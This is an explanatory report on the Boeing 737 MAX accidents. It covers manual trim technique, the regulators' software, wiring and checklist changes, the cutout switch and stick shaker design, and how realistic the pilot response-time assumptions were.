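Pilots can make a stiff trim wheel easier to turn with the "roller coaster" technique. They first raise the nose as far as they can, then briefly relax their pull on the column, though instinct tells them to keep pulling. The elevator moves back toward neutral, which takes much of the load off the stabilizer, and the nose begins to fall. One pilot winds the wheel quickly while it is easier to turn. Then they pull again to slow or stop the descent, and repeat the cycle until the aircraft is back in trim.

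AVweb's *Rollercoaster Technique Could Have Helped 737 MAX Crews* describes a simulator session, first reported by Aviation Week, in which crews recreated the Ethiopian accident using the procedures in force after the Lion Air crash. The captain had to pull hard to keep the aircraft level, and the first officer could not move the trim wheel through a full turn. The crews could not add enough nose-up trim by hand until they used the roller-coaster technique.

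Relaxing the pull freed the wheel, which supports the explanation that the pilots' own pull helped to lock it. But those crews knew which accident they were flying and what was wrong with the aircraft, so their success is weak evidence that a surprised crew would have thought of the technique.

Releasing the pull also loses height. When the crew's pull slackened near the end of flight 302, the descent rate went from about 100 feet a minute to more than 5,000 in three and a half seconds. MCAS had just moved the stabilizer further nose-down, so a controlled release earlier in the flight would have been gentler. Still, ten seconds at 5,000 feet a minute loses more than 800 feet. If a crew managed ten turns in each release, 40 turns would take four releases.

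When the crew of flight 302 used the cutout switches, they were only 1,500 feet above the airfield, where even one release would have been dangerous. By the time they restored the power, they had climbed to about 6,200 feet above the airfield, close to the area's minimum safe altitude of 14,000 feet above sea level. They might have had room for the technique then, but they would have had to let the nose fall deliberately in an aircraft that had been tending to dive since the flaps came up.

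The FAA left the roller coaster maneuver out of the stabilizer checklists it rewrote in 2020. It says the new training covers techniques for using manual trim effectively, but did not name them in its reply to pilots. Because the maneuver loses altitude, omitting it is defensible if the aircraft can no longer get far enough out of trim to require it. The argument for the new design therefore depends heavily on that limit on mistrim.

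### What the regulators changed

The FAA cleared the modified MAX in November 2020, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) followed in January 2021. Both relied first on making flight 302's mistrim very unlikely to happen again. The new software limits how far any foreseeable failure of the speed trim system, which includes MCAS, can move the stabilizer. The FAA's criterion is that pilots must be able to control the nose with the column alone, without exceptional skill, strength or alertness.

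EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes the same protection from the crew's side. The flight computers now monitor trim commands and stop any unintended nose-down command that the crew could not easily recover from by hand.

Software cannot stop every runaway, however. EASA also found that a failure in a bundle of wires between the cockpit and the stabilizer could make the motor run by itself. The original certification should have ruled this out. The regulators required Boeing to separate the wires, which removes that cause of a large mistrim.

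The regulators then assessed the wheel for the cases that remained. The FAA combined three kinds of evidence:

- an analysis of how the wheel's force changes with air pressure and mistrim
- strength measurements on men and women with a range of body sizes
- flight tests, at speeds up to the maximum operating speed and with mistrims well beyond what the new software should allow

It concluded that turning the wheel does not require exceptional strength or any special handling technique.

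According to FlightGlobal, EASA's own standard requires that "a single pilot at the lower end of the human capability" can move the wheel with one or two hands. This applies to any mistrim that a failure could cause, unless the failure has been shown to be extremely improbable, a term regulators use for failures expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Boeing adopted the method EASA proposed for demonstrating that the wheel meets the standard.

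The one-pilot requirement addresses the shortage of free hands on flight 302. Together with the FAA's criterion for the column, it lets one pilot fly while the other turns the trim wheel. Both criteria are needed because a light wheel is little help if both pilots have to pull on the column, and even with a light column the crew must be able to get back into trim for landing.

The wheel should therefore be usable after any failure that regulators consider likely enough to plan for. But the FAA's flight tests don't show that it would work in flight 302's situation, because they only went up to the maximum operating speed, 340 knots, and flight 302 was flying above 360. The agency's reply to commenters gives no forces in pounds and no number of people tested, so readers cannot compare its results with the 2019 rig measurements. The physics of the wheel has not changed, and a crew that somehow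 reached 2.5 units of mistrim at 360 knots would probably still be unable to turn it.

EASA's finding that the wheel forces are acceptable depends on crews using the new procedures and completing the new training, not just on the hardware. For one failure case, which it calls a "trim re-sync failure", EASA relied partly on other authorities' tests because the pandemic limited its pilots' access to Boeing's engineering simulator. It planned to complete that work after the aircraft returned to service.

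### The new runaway stabilizer checklist

The revised checklist applies when the stabilizer moves without a command, either continuously or in a way that does not suit the flight conditions. The second half of that wording covers a fault that, like MCAS, starts and stops. Pilots must know these steps by heart:

1. Hold the control column firmly.
2. Disengage the autopilot and the autothrottle if they are on.
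3. Control the nose and the airspeed with the column and the thrust levers.
4. Use the electric trim to reduce the force on the column.
5. If the runaway stopped when the autopilot disengaged, leave the autopilot and autothrottle off and go no further.
6. If the runaway continues, move both switches to cutout.
7. If it still continues, grip the trim wheel and hold it.

The crew then trims by hand. According to notes in the checklist, two pilots can turn the wheel together, and slowing down reduces the load on the stabilizer, which may make the wheel easier to turn.

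Steps 3 and 4 deal with what made the wheel so stiff on flight 302. A crew that controls its speed and trims before the cutout will have a lighter wheel and fewer turns to make. But under step 4, pilots need only reduce the force on the column, not trim until it is gone. The captain of flight 302 also trimmed before the cutout and still left about 2.5 units to correct. A crew in a hurry could make the same mistake and believe it had completed the step.

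The FAA also rewrote the checklist for a stabilizer that no longer responds to electric trim. It includes steps for crews who cannot move the wheel at all, who should expect higher forces on the column during the approach and landing and plan to land with the flaps at 15 degrees. The pilots in the Addis Ababa simulator, with the stabilizer at 2.3 units, tried to return for a landing using only the column and failed. The new advice makes sense only if the stabilizer stops much closer to trim than that.

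Pilots' unions, airlines and individuals objected to parts of this package when the FAA published its draft. The FAA changed some checklist wording but kept the manual trim system and the runaway steps as they were.

| Objection | FAA's reply |
|---|---|
| Some pilots may lack the strength to pull the column or turn the wheel, so they should take a yearly strength test | The new software limits the mistrim, and tests on a range of people showed that the wheel does not need exceptional strength |
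| The wheel may not give enough mechanical advantage, and it is unclear whether anyone tested it in flight | Flight tests covered mistrims well beyond those the new design allows |
| The runaway checklist has too many steps to memorize | Merging steps would leave the same number of actions and make it easier to miss one |
| Crews need one combined checklist for a fault that disturbs both the airspeed readings and the trim | Checklists have to work for all failures, and with the new MCAS the order of the two is not critical |
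| A single failure might still force a crew to stop the stabilizer by gripping the wheel | No single failure will prevent safe flight and landing, and gripping the wheel is an extra layer of protection |

The FAA's replies on strength are reasonable as far as they go, but they summarize the results without figures, so commenters have to take them on trust. The Allied Pilots Association, the Air Line Pilots Association and the British Airline Pilots Association were among those who had raised concerns about the forces. A table of measured forces and the share of people who could apply them would have answered those concerns better than a general assurance.

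The British union and Ethiopian Airlines were among those who asked for a combined checklist. Their request fits flight 302, where one bad sensor gave the crew grounds for two drills at once. The FAA's answer is stronger here, because the new MCAS should not respond to one faulty sensor, so the two problems should rarely occur together. Either drill, followed fully, would also have slowed the aircraft. With the flaps up, the revised airspeed drill sets the engines to 75 percent of their rated fan speed, while flight 302's engines stayed at about 94 percent. Still, a crew facing both problems has to recall and carry out two sets of memorized steps under pressure.

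### Simulators with the wrong feel

Much of this depends on pilots having turned the wheel in training. EASA required every MAX crew to complete one-time training, including practice with stabilizer trim and a runaway stabilizer, before flying the aircraft again. Such practice can do harm if the simulator's wheel is easier to turn than the real one, because a crew might then expect to correct a large mistrim by hand at high speed and leave too much of the correction to be made with the wheel.

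FlightGlobal reports that training organizations must therefore check the forces on the simulator's trim wheel. If the forces are not good enough for the training, EASA requires the operator to declare the simulator unsuitable for practicing manual trim, and the FAA has a similar ban. EASA's final order, *AD No. 2021-0039* (2021), covers simulators and pilot training as well as changes to the aircraft's software and wiring.

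## What else is lost when a faulty function is switched off?

The cutout switches on a 737 MAX stop the faulty automatic trim, but they also disable the thumb switches, even if those are working properly. The crew can then move the stabilizer only with the trim wheel, so practice with it matters.

EASA's flight tests confirmed that the aircraft remains stable and can land safely without MCAS. The crew of flight 302 needed to switch off MCAS but keep the use of the electric trim motor. No switch in their cockpit did that, although one on earlier 737s would have.

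### Two switches with different jobs

Every 737 has two trim cutout switches side by side, behind the throttles. According to the FAA, the switches had separate functions on models before the MAX. The "main" switch cut off the pilots' thumb switches, and the "auto" switch cut off every trim command from the flight computers, including those from the autopilot and the speed trim system, which MCAS is part of. On the MAX, Boeing wired the two switches in series as a primary and a backup, so either one stops all electric trim.

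The separate switches date from when the 737 had one trim motor for the pilots and another for the autopilot. Satcom Guru's *Connecting the Dots* (2019), a blog post by the former Boeing flight-controls engineer Peter Lemme, explains that Boeing combined the motors on the 737 NG, the generation before the MAX, but kept both electrical connections along with both switches.

Baker and Gates (2019), in *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, used flight manuals to show what had changed. Boeing told them that the new wiring matched its drill for a runaway stabilizer, which had always called for both switches. The old checklists support Boeing's account of the drill, and Lemme himself lists using the switches together among the principles of the older system. Boeing kept two switches so that the cockpit would be the same as on other 737s. Wiring them in series also has a safety advantage,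 because if one fails to break the circuit, the other still can.

Lemme attributes the redesign partly to Boeing's changes to the trim system for MCAS, and says he cannot see the other reasons for it. Boeing did not tell Baker and Gates why the 737 originally had two switches with different functions.

Pilots moving to the MAX had little chance of learning about the change from the FAA, whose list of differences between the models mentioned only the new labels on the switch panel.

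### Would the old switches have saved flight 302?

Lemme told Baker and Gates that he had "no doubt" the Ethiopian crew would have been fine with the old switches. He argued that Boeing could have told pilots after the Lion Air crash to flip only the switch that cut off automatic trim and keep trimming with the thumb switches.

The recorder data make this plausible, since the motor needed to run for only about 11 more seconds to undo what MCAS had done. The captain's habit of pressing the thumb switch briefly would also have mattered much less. With MCAS cut off and the thumb switches working, nothing would have undone his corrections, so a dozen short presses would have worked as well as one long one.

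When the crew restored the power, MCAS became active again. The switches on an older 737 would also have let them restore power only to the pilots' trim controls, and the last nose-down movement would not have happened.

But this depends on the crew using only one switch, and their checklist called for two. A crew that followed it exactly on an older 737 would also have lost the thumb switches and been left with the same wheel. A veteran Boeing test pilot and Dennis Tajer, a 737 captain and spokesman for the Allied Pilots Association, told Baker and Gates that they knew of no procedure for using only one switch. Boeing also objected to any suggestion that pilots should depart from the checklist.

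So the old wiring would have helped flight 302 only if Boeing had also changed the instructions it sent out in November 2018, or if the crew had improvised. Lemme's argument assumes new instructions, so it is a reasonable criticism of Boeing's choices, but he is too certain about the outcome. The crew would still have been flying too fast, with the stick shaker running and the captain's display wrong.

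Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, defended the simpler arrangement. He told the reporters that pilots pulling on the column with 80 to 100 pounds of force are bad at troubleshooting and "need some gut-level instinctive things to do". In the classic runaway, an electrical fault keeps the motor turning. The safe response is to remove all the motor's power, because a pilot who cuts off only the automatic half has to be right about where the fault lies.

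A crew that turns off the wrong switch first loses time. If the fault were in the thumb-switch circuit, and pulling the column did not interrupt it, the motor would keep adding mistrim at 0.2 units a second. If the crew took five seconds to find out that "auto" was the wrong switch, the motor would add one unit in that time.

### Cutting off MCAS and nothing else

When the FAA published its plan for returning the MAX to service, many commenters asked it to restore the old switch functions. Others wanted a dedicated MCAS off switch with a guard and a light. The FAA refused both requests because the new software shuts down MCAS automatically when it detects certain failures. The pilots then have no reason to use the cutout switches, and their thumb switches keep working.

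The software now does, in effect, what the old "auto" switch could have done, and the crew does not have to diagnose anything. It switches off the whole speed trim system for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. This handles a false sensor reading better than either set of switches, but it covers only the failures that the software detects. For any other runaway, the crew still has the broad cutout and the wheel.

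That cutout disables the autopilot's trim as well as the thumb switches. The runaway stabilizer checklist also forbids pilots to use the autopilot, so they must fly by hand until they land. One commenter pointed out that aircraft without a working autopilot are not allowed to fly at the higher altitudes where traffic is spaced more closely.

Two commenters suggested extending the flaps after an MCAS failure. The crew of Lion Air 610 had done this without knowing its effect on MCAS. It switched off MCAS but left the thumb switches working. The FAA rejected the idea because the new MCAS does not require an urgent response, and because extending flaps at high speed could damage them and make the aircraft harder to control. Extending them at flight 302's speed could therefore have been dangerous.

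### A warning with no off switch

The false stick shaker was a different problem because the pilots had no normal way to switch it off. They could silence it only by pulling its circuit breaker, a panel-mounted safety switch that protects the wiring.

Several pilots' unions, Ethiopian Airlines and the aviation authority of the United Arab Emirates asked for a way to suppress an erroneous stick shaker, including a checklist step for pulling the breaker. The FAA tried out a procedure with such a step and decided against it. It accepted that the shaker could distract a crew, but gave these reasons:

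- The shaker does not affect whether pilots can control the aircraft.
- Not every pilot can conveniently reach the breakers from the normal seated position.
- The checklist for unreliable airspeed is already long, and searching for a breaker would add to it.
- A pilot who pulled the wrong breaker could create another hazard.
- The new software had already removed the largest source of workload, the repeated MCAS inputs.

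EASA, by contrast, approved a revised airspeed procedure that let pilots pull the breaker, because its simulator evaluation had found that the original procedure gave the crew too much work.

The regulators were focused on different parts of the same flight. Finding a breaker is hard in the first minutes, when both pilots are busy, and the crew of flight 302 almost certainly could not have spared a hand for it. Over the following hour, the shaker makes it harder for a crew to read checklists, talk to each other and prepare to land. An optional step lets crews stop the shaker later without requiring anything of them in the first minutes, so EASA's choice seems better, provided crews understand that they should fly the aircraft before they look for the breaker.

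Silencing the shaker can also remove a working stall warning. The left and right warnings work separately, so pulling the breaker on the faulty side can leave the other intact. A pilot who pulls the wrong breaker disables the working warning while the false alarm continues.

### What the law now requires

According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), Canada's regulator believed the constant noise and vibration affected pilots' ability to keep flying safely, and it required Boeing to add a proper switch as part of the aircraft's return to service.

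The United States Congress then made a similar requirement law. According to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*, in December 2022 Congress waived a deadline that would have held the MAX 7 and MAX 10, two versions not yet approved, to a newer standard for cockpit alerts, and in exchange required safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes the required enhancements as an enhanced angle-of-attack system and a means to shut off stall warnings and overspeed alerts, or equivalents. The deadlines run from the approval of the MAX 10, which the FAA certified on October 20, 2026 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026).

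| Date | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| From October 2027 | The FAA may not issue a first airworthiness certificate to any newly built 737 MAX without the improvements |
| From October 2029 | No 737 MAX may operate without them, including those already in service |

The second date falls more than ten years after flight 302. Now that the MAX 10 is certified, Boeing plans to fit the new system to every MAX it builds and to offer a retrofit for those already built. The FAA still has to approve the changes for the other models, and airlines have to install them. Until then, some MAX aircraft will have a stick shaker switch and others won't.

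The enhanced system mainly tries to make the switch unnecessary. Software runs five checks on whether each sensor behaves as it should in a given phase of flight. Boeing describes three of them:

- During takeoff, the sensor's vane should swing briefly to a high reading as the nose comes up.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed, the reading should fall to near zero.
- A sensor that has hit a bird may jump to a very high reading and lose the electric current that keeps it free of ice.

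If a sensor fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value so that the error does not spread to other systems. An "AOA FAIL" message on the pilots' main displays shows whether the left or the right sensor has failed, so the crew has less to diagnose before choosing what to switch off. The older "AOA DISAGREE" alert shows only that the two sensors differ, and a Boeing software error had left it inactive on MAX aircraft without an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

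If bad data still gets through, a pilot can pull a switch to stop the shaking. Boeing's test pilots simulated sensor failures in flight and report that the software caught them each time. Its engineers also searched several million flight records from the 737 NG and MAX for sensor failures and concluded that the new checks would have caught them all.

That is good evidence about faults like those in the past. The second check should reject a false reading like the left sensor's on flight 302. It is weaker evidence about new kinds of failure. Boeing also gives no figure for how often the checks would have rejected a healthy sensor.

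The requirement for overspeed alerts is harder to judge. In 2020 the FAA had turned down a request for a way to silence the overspeed warning, saying that it was unrelated to the fault the agency was correcting. On flight 302, silencing the stick shaker would have removed a distracting false alarm, but the overspeed warning was one of the few correct alerts in the cockpit. To silence only the shaker, the crew would have had to know which warning was false while the captain's airspeed display was reading too low.

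### Lufthansa 1829

Some aircraft let pilots switch off a source of bad data, but the 737 does not. A commenter asked the FAA to let a captain display the first officer's airspeed and altitude when their own were wrong, and the agency replied that the request was outside the scope of its order. On Airbus aircraft, pilots can switch off individual air data units, the computers that turn sensor readings into airspeed, altitude and angle of attack. In November 2014, a Lufthansa crew had to use those switches to stop a function that had no off switch of its own.

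Flight 1829, an Airbus A321, was flying from Bilbao to Munich with 109 people on board. Airbus flight computers include flight-envelope protection, which stops pilots from taking the aircraft beyond certain limits. If the angle of attack gets too close to the stalling angle, the computers lower the nose, and pilots cannot fully overrule them by pulling back on the sidestick.

The A321 has three angle-of-attack sensors, and its computers compare them so that they can reject a reading that disagrees with the other two. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found that two sensors had frozen in place at nearly the same angle during the climb, so the computers rejected the correct reading from the third. The angle that triggers stall protection decreases as the aircraft nears the speed of sound. When it fell below the frozen reading, the computers pushed the nose down.

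The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots leveled it, and they then had to hold the stick back to stay level. On the advice of technicians on the ground, they switched off air data units. This put the flight controls into a simpler mode, called alternate law, in which the protection no longer acts. The flight landed safely in Munich.

The crew had time to ask for advice because they could hold the aircraft level. Another crew might not be able to, so in December 2014 EASA issued an emergency directive for the A320 family, warning that in the worst case even full back stick might not stop the descent. If the nose keeps dropping in this way, pilots must immediately switch off two air data units and leave the third on.

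The directive has pilots remove the protection with two switches, chosen without much thought, so they do not need to work out which sensors have frozen. This also removes two of the three sources of airspeed, leaving nothing to check the third against, and the pilots must avoid a stall without automatic help. These losses are worth accepting when the aircraft is diving and will not respond to the stick.

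Many people who commented on the MAX wanted it to have a third angle-of-attack sensor, or a calculated substitute, so that MCAS could keep working after one sensor failed. The FAA replied that the aircraft can land safely without MCAS, and Lufthansa 1829 supports the FAA's preference for shutting the function down. Voting among three sensors works well when they fail independently, but if two fail together, as they did on that flight, it can keep a protection running on bad data, and the crew then needs some way to switch it off.

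### Narrow and broad cutouts

The controls in these cases differ both in how much they remove and in what a pilot must know before using them.

| Control | What it stops | What goes with it | What the pilot must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Auto" switch on older 737s, used alone | All trim commands from the flight computers | The autopilot's trim and speed trim | That the fault is in the automatic trim |
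| Either cutout switch on the MAX | All electric trim | The thumb switches, and the autopilot under the checklist | That the stabilizer is moving wrongly |
| Stick shaker breaker | The shaker on one side | Any genuine stall warning from that side | That the warning is false, and which breaker to pull |
| Two air data units on the A320 family | The nose-down protection | Automatic stall protection and two airspeed sources | That pulling the stick back does not stop the nose dropping |

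A narrow cutout keeps more of the working functions on, but a pilot can use it safely only after diagnosing the fault correctly. A broad cutout works against more faults, and a pilot can choose it from the symptom alone, but it leaves more to do by hand. How serious that is depends on how much manual work there is and whether a person can do it. The trim wheel was enough for that work on Lion Air 043, but not on flight 302.

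The timing of a broad cutout is therefore as important as the choice of switch. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, noted that Boeing's own assumptions and tests treated the thumb switches as the main way to stop a runaway stabilizer. A crew that goes straight to the cutout disables the control that the design relied on first. The panel recommended that the FAA put more emphasis on trimming before the cutout and allow for crews who do the two in the wrong order.

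## How quickly do people respond, compared with what designers assume?

Boeing designed MCAS assuming that pilots would recognize and counter an unwanted stabilizer movement within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. When such movements occurred in service, the quickest crew to use the cutout switches did so 38 seconds after MCAS first acted.

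### Where the four seconds came from

Boeing took the figure from the FAA. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (September 2020) traces it to an FAA advisory circular on automatic flight systems, a type of document that describes acceptable ways of meeting a rule. Under the circular, a manufacturer could presume that pilots would recognize a runaway stabilizer and complete the procedure for it within four seconds, with one second for recognizing the fault and three for reacting.

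The Joint Authorities Technical Review looked for the research behind the response times designers assume and found none. It added that, judging by past accidents, pilots may take much longer.

Boeing gave American investigators a fuller account of its reasoning, which appears in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Four assumptions, which Boeing applied to all its models, mattered most:

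- Pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would take no exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Pilots would follow the emergency steps they had memorized.

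The third closely follows the FAA's guide to flight testing, which told manufacturers to assume "immediate action". Heavy forces on the column were therefore "not considered to exist for any significant duration". The crew of flight 302 pulled against such forces for more than two minutes.

Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond affected how much protection MCAS needed. Manufacturers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the worse the rating, the rarer the failure has to be. Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as major, meaning it might reduce control of the aircraft or add to the crew's workload. That rating did not require a second sensor. Under the FAA's general guidance, a single component's failure should never lead to a catastrophe, so if Boeing had assumed that some pilots would respond too late, it would have struggled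 to justify using one sensor.

### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

On November 1, 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed two test pilots about recent simulator sessions in which the stabilizer ran away during a wind-up turn, a test maneuver where the pilot steadily tightens a turn. One pilot, with good teamwork, recognized the fault and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch, had less help trimming the nose up by hand, and found the condition "catastrophic".

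The engineer asked whether pilots trained on the system would respond fast enough for Boeing to rate the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic. The catastrophic rating would assume "that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough". According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the employee who replied had flown one of the sessions and reacted more quickly, and thought the question needed more analysis.

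Boeing recorded the result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, the last more than a year after the FAA certified the MAX. The documents listed four seconds as the typical reaction time. In the slow case, the pilot could not stop the aircraft from going too fast, which made the failure catastrophic.

At least four Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA had prepared, reviewed, approved or received these documents. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the slow response, and no rule specifically required them to. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that he first learned of it while preparing for his 2020 interview with them.

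Boeing's figures came from a very small test in which one pilot responded in time and another did not. Such a test is weak evidence of how often airline crews would be slow, and it gives no basis for treating the faster pilot as typical.

Small tests are bad at ruling out rare slow responses. If 20 pilots all respond in time, the true share of slow pilots could still be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. To show that the share is below 1 percent, a manufacturer would need to test about 300 pilots and find no slow responses.

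### How much mistrim each second adds

MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. At its usual rate of 0.27 degrees a second, it reached that limit in just over two seconds, so it made little difference whether a pilot reacted after four seconds or ten. In March 2016, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, and the company raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The movement could then last 9.3 seconds, and each second of delay during that time made the mistrim worse.

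| Delay before the pilot stops MCAS, seconds | Mistrim with the original limit, units | Mistrim with the 2016 limit, units | Time on the thumb switches to undo the 2016 figure, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 5 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 12 to 13 |

The last column uses the rate at which the captain of flight 302 trimmed, about 0.2 units a second. After ten seconds, MCAS has finished moving the stabilizer, and the mistrim is more than twice what it was after four seconds. The mistrim passes 1.5 units in under six seconds. With that much mistrim at 340 knots, the testers in Seattle could not turn the trim wheel with one hand.

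According to the NTSB, Boeing's pilots tried the stronger version in a simulator, and the company kept the same hazard rating. The international review panel found that Boeing had not added the change to some of the safety documents it gave the FAA.

The table covers only one activation. MCAS could start again five seconds after a pilot released the thumb switches, so responding within four seconds was not enough unless the pilot also reversed the trim MCAS had applied. If a pilot stopped every activation after exactly four seconds, but with only a tap on the switch, three activations would take about 22 seconds and add about 3.2 units of mistrim, less the little that each tap recovers. That is more than one full activation would cause if the pilot did nothing.

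Boeing's engineers had noticed this risk. In June 2016, a test pilot saw MCAS undo his trimming, and an engineer asked about it. A colleague replied that he did not think it was a safety problem, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". A meeting two days later also covered a sensor that falsely read high. The participants decided no redesign was necessary, because other systems, including the stick shaker, would be reacting too, and MCAS was "small in comparison".

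After the Lion Air crash, investigators found in a simulator that two activations with no correction made the column too heavy to move.

### A fault that never came alone

The engineers at that meeting expected a bad sensor to set off other warnings, but Boeing's simulator tests left those warnings out. To see how pilots would handle a false activation, Boeing made the stabilizer move as fast and for as long as MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping and felt the column getting heavier, but everything else in the cockpit was normal.

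On the three flights where MCAS activated by mistake, the bad sensor also set off the stick shaker and made the captain's speed and altitude readings differ from the first officer's. The crew of flight 302 also got a general caution alert. The NTSB found that Boeing had not considered, in either its simulator tests or its written safety assessment, how these alerts together might affect which procedure pilots did first.

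Boeing said it was testing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. That is a fair way to measure whether they can handle the aircraft, but it removes most of the difficulty of working out what is wrong, and the four-second figure was supposed to include the time this takes.

NASA researchers cited by the NTSB had already found in 2005 that competing alerts can overload people's attention, causing them to focus too narrowly and respond late or in the wrong order. In 1996, an FAA team had warned that extra alerts after a major failure could make it hard for crews to tell which failure came first. The NTSB also pointed to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its crew received a series of failure messages but could not connect them to the blocked speed sensors or to the right procedure.

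EASA also concluded that the MAX crews did not react as Boeing had assumed. It noted that the previous generation of 737s relies heavily on the crew's reactions to manage a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor, but those aircraft have no MCAS to move the stabilizer at the same time.

The FAA had begun to doubt the assumptions before the second crash. In January 2019, one of its offices began reviewing how the agency had certified MCAS. According to Aviation Week, the draft concluded that Boeing had met every requirement but implied that the assumptions about pilot reaction time were wrong. Senior managers were still reviewing the draft when flight 302 crashed, and the FAA never finished it.

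### What the NTSB asked for, and what has changed

The NTSB's findings were about certification, and it did not analyze what the accident pilots did. It made seven recommendations to the FAA:

1. Require Boeing to recheck every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumes an immediate, correct response from pilots, taking all possible alerts into account, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary.
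2. Require the same of manufacturers of all other airliners with American approval.
3. Tell foreign regulators about the second recommendation and encourage them to check their own processes.
4. Develop reliable methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to serious failures.
5. Write those methods into regulations and guidance, and reconsider the response times that the guidance already allows.
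6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that make clear to pilots which failure matters most.
7. Require such tools on airliners.

Indonesia's investigators repeated all seven of the NTSB's recommendations in their final report on the Lion Air crash. NTSB chairman Sumwalt warned the US Senate in his 2019 testimony, *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX*, that the FAA was still using the same process to certify new aircraft.

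The MAX has changed the most since then. EASA reviewed the crew reactions that Boeing assumed for the redesigned aircraft and found none of them unreasonable, mainly because the new software stops dangerous nose-down movements itself. Much less now depends on how quickly the pilots react.

Progress on the general rules has been slower. FAA (2021) promised to carry out all the MAX recommendations together with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020. The Act added a section to the U.S. Code, *Pilot training requirements*, that covers response times. Before the FAA approves a new or amended airliner design, the manufacturer must show that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond to abnormal conditions. Those assumptions must be based on test data, analysis or another technical method, and must reflect what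 human factors experts generally accept.

This would rule out relying on a figure that nobody can trace to a study. However, the requirement begins only on the day after the FAA issues certain regulations under the same Act, and the legal text gives no calendar date.

In 2022, the FAA was still promising to evaluate its rules and policy on how people and machines interact (FAA, 2022). Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz then reviewed the research for the agency and, in *Human Factors Information and Processes* (2024), listed checking manufacturers' assumptions about response times and error rates as a gap that still needed work. So the testing methods that the NTSB had asked for in 2019 were not ready by early 2024.

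Their review also gives a reason not to replace four seconds with some other number. The more specific a measurement is, such as the seconds that pilots took in one situation, the less it applies elsewhere. A longer standard time would have been safer for MCAS, but designers still could not have learned from it what happens when several alerts go off at once.

A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association included assumptions about crews, response times and the choice of representative pilots among the twelve topics in GAMA (2023). The choice of pilots matters because a company's test pilots know its aircraft far better than most airline crews do. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) describes a method for predicting the errors that a qualified crew might make in normal and abnormal conditions. Manufacturers can use the method when seeking approval,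 but its publication does not require them to.

The law on alerts is further along. Since December 27, 2022, the FAA may not approve a new airliner type unless its alerting system separates warnings, cautions and less urgent advisories and helps the crew decide what to do first. The requirement covers much of what the NTSB wanted from diagnostic tools, but only for new designs whose manufacturers applied for approval on or after December 27, 2020. Among airliners already flying, the same section requires changes only to the 737 MAX, which must have its sensor and alert improvements by October 2029.

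The FAA has also proposed a rule that might have led Boeing to disclose its ten-second result. *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) would require manufacturers to give the agency safety-critical information about an airliner design and keep it up to date. How much this would help depends on whether a slow response in an early simulator session counts as safety-critical.

### Pilots who expect the emergency and pilots who don't

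Boeing's test pilots knew they were in a test. Two experiments from the 2010s show how much that can matter, even when pilots know the emergency well.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies they had to practice regularly: a stall, wind shear close to the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff. Each pilot faced each emergency both in the form familiar from training and in a less predictable form. The pilots responded correctly and much alike to the familiar form, but their responses to the unexpected form were less appropriate and varied widely.

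That variation matters more for an override than the average. A designer who watches pilots in the familiar version sees similar, competent responses and may conclude that a tight time limit is safe. The slow or mistaken responses appear only when the pilots don't know what is coming.

*The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman et al., 2017) tested how well 20 airline pilots recovered from a stall in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them, although they had practiced it.

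Both experiments had small samples and neither involved a runaway stabilizer, so they cannot provide a better figure than four seconds. They probably also understate the effect of surprise, because pilots in a simulator know that something may go wrong, whereas most airline pilots fly for years without a serious failure.

### Drivers taking control back

Researchers have timed drivers far more often than pilots, because automated cars may have to hand control back at short notice. They usually measure takeover time, from the car's request until the driver starts to steer or brake.

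Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20, so the overall average is weak support for assuming that drivers need three or four seconds. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, so studies that repeat the event underestimate how long a first takeover takes.

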